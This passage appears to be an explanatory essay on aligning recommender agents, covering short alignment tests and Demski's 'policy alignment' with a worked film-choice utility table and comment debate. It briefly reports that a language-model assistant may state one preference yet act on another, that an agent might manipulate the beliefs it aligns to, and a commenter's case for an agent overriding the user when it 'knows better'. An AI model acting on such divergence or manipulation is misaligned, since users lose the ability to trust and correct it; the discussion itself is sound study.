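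Brown and colleagues prove that short tests of this kind can establish exact alignment if the agent always acts to maximise a reward function that is a weighted sum of features the agent shares with the person. They also show that if the tester can design the test environments, two are enough to establish alignment across an infinite family of others. The agent that misreads the tired learner would fail the first question, as long as that question was about this user after these three openings rather than learners in general.

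The two assumptions exclude some of the failures that matter most for a recommender. A test written in terms of genre and length can't reveal that the agent has no concept of subtitles. An assistant built on a language model may state the right preference and then act on another, so its answers don't guarantee its behaviour. The tester must also know the right answers, which still have to be elicited from the user. And a recommender that keeps learning from clicks may change its policy after it passes the test.

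### Whose beliefs should the policy use?

The formula for policy value takes its utilities from the user, but it also requires probabilities. Frequencies from past evenings can determine these for a policy that has been used before. For a new policy, the agent and the user may disagree about the probabilities. Demski argues in *Policy Alignment* that the agent can then do something the user rejects, even if it knows the user's utilities perfectly.

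Suppose a user would value an absorbing film at 10, a boring one at 0 and the next episode of a familiar series at 6. The agent estimates an 80% chance that an obscure film will absorb this user, but the user estimates only 30%.

| | Obscure film | Familiar series | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's utilities, agent's beliefs | 8 | 6 | film |
| User's utilities, user's beliefs | 3 | 6 | series |

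A standard value-learning agent follows the first row. Demski proposes that a helper should approximate the second row and do what the user would want it to do, which he calls policy alignment. He adds that an observer can't separate a user's beliefs from their utilities using choices alone. Someone who never buys travel insurance may think accidents are unlikely or may not mind the loss, and both explanations can fit the same behaviour. An agent that aims for the policy the user would choose doesn't have to decide between them.

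The main objection in the comments is that the agent may know better than the user. If it knows the winning lottery numbers, it should buy the ticket, even if the user would have refused. Demski answers that the user is judging the policy "buy a ticket when you are confident of the numbers". A user who considers the agent well calibrated about lotteries will approve of that policy, and one who doesn't has good reason to object. The commenter replies that an agent that did know the numbers, but had no chance to explain how, would then leave the money unclaimed. The commenter would be happy with an agent that had the true utilities and beliefs, even if it couldn't justify them to people. Demski doesn't necessarily object to that standard, but points out that people would have no grounds for trusting such an agent.

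The agent might persuade the user by explaining its plan first, but the same commenter points out that it would then be aligning itself with beliefs it can manipulate. Another commenter rejects the whole idea because a clever helper is meant to achieve things its user couldn't foresee. A third would let the agent use its own beliefs but have it ask the user whenever its choice differs too much from what the user would approve.

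That last suggestion suits a recommender best. It lets the agent use what it knows about films the user has never heard of. It also works for the tired learner, who would say no if asked whether three evenings of short videos should lead to more of them. However, the agent must know roughly what the user would approve of, and a relaxer who feels guilty about watching short videos might also say no. Disagreements about probabilities are easy to resolve with films, though, because the user can agree to try the obscure film once and rate it afterwards.
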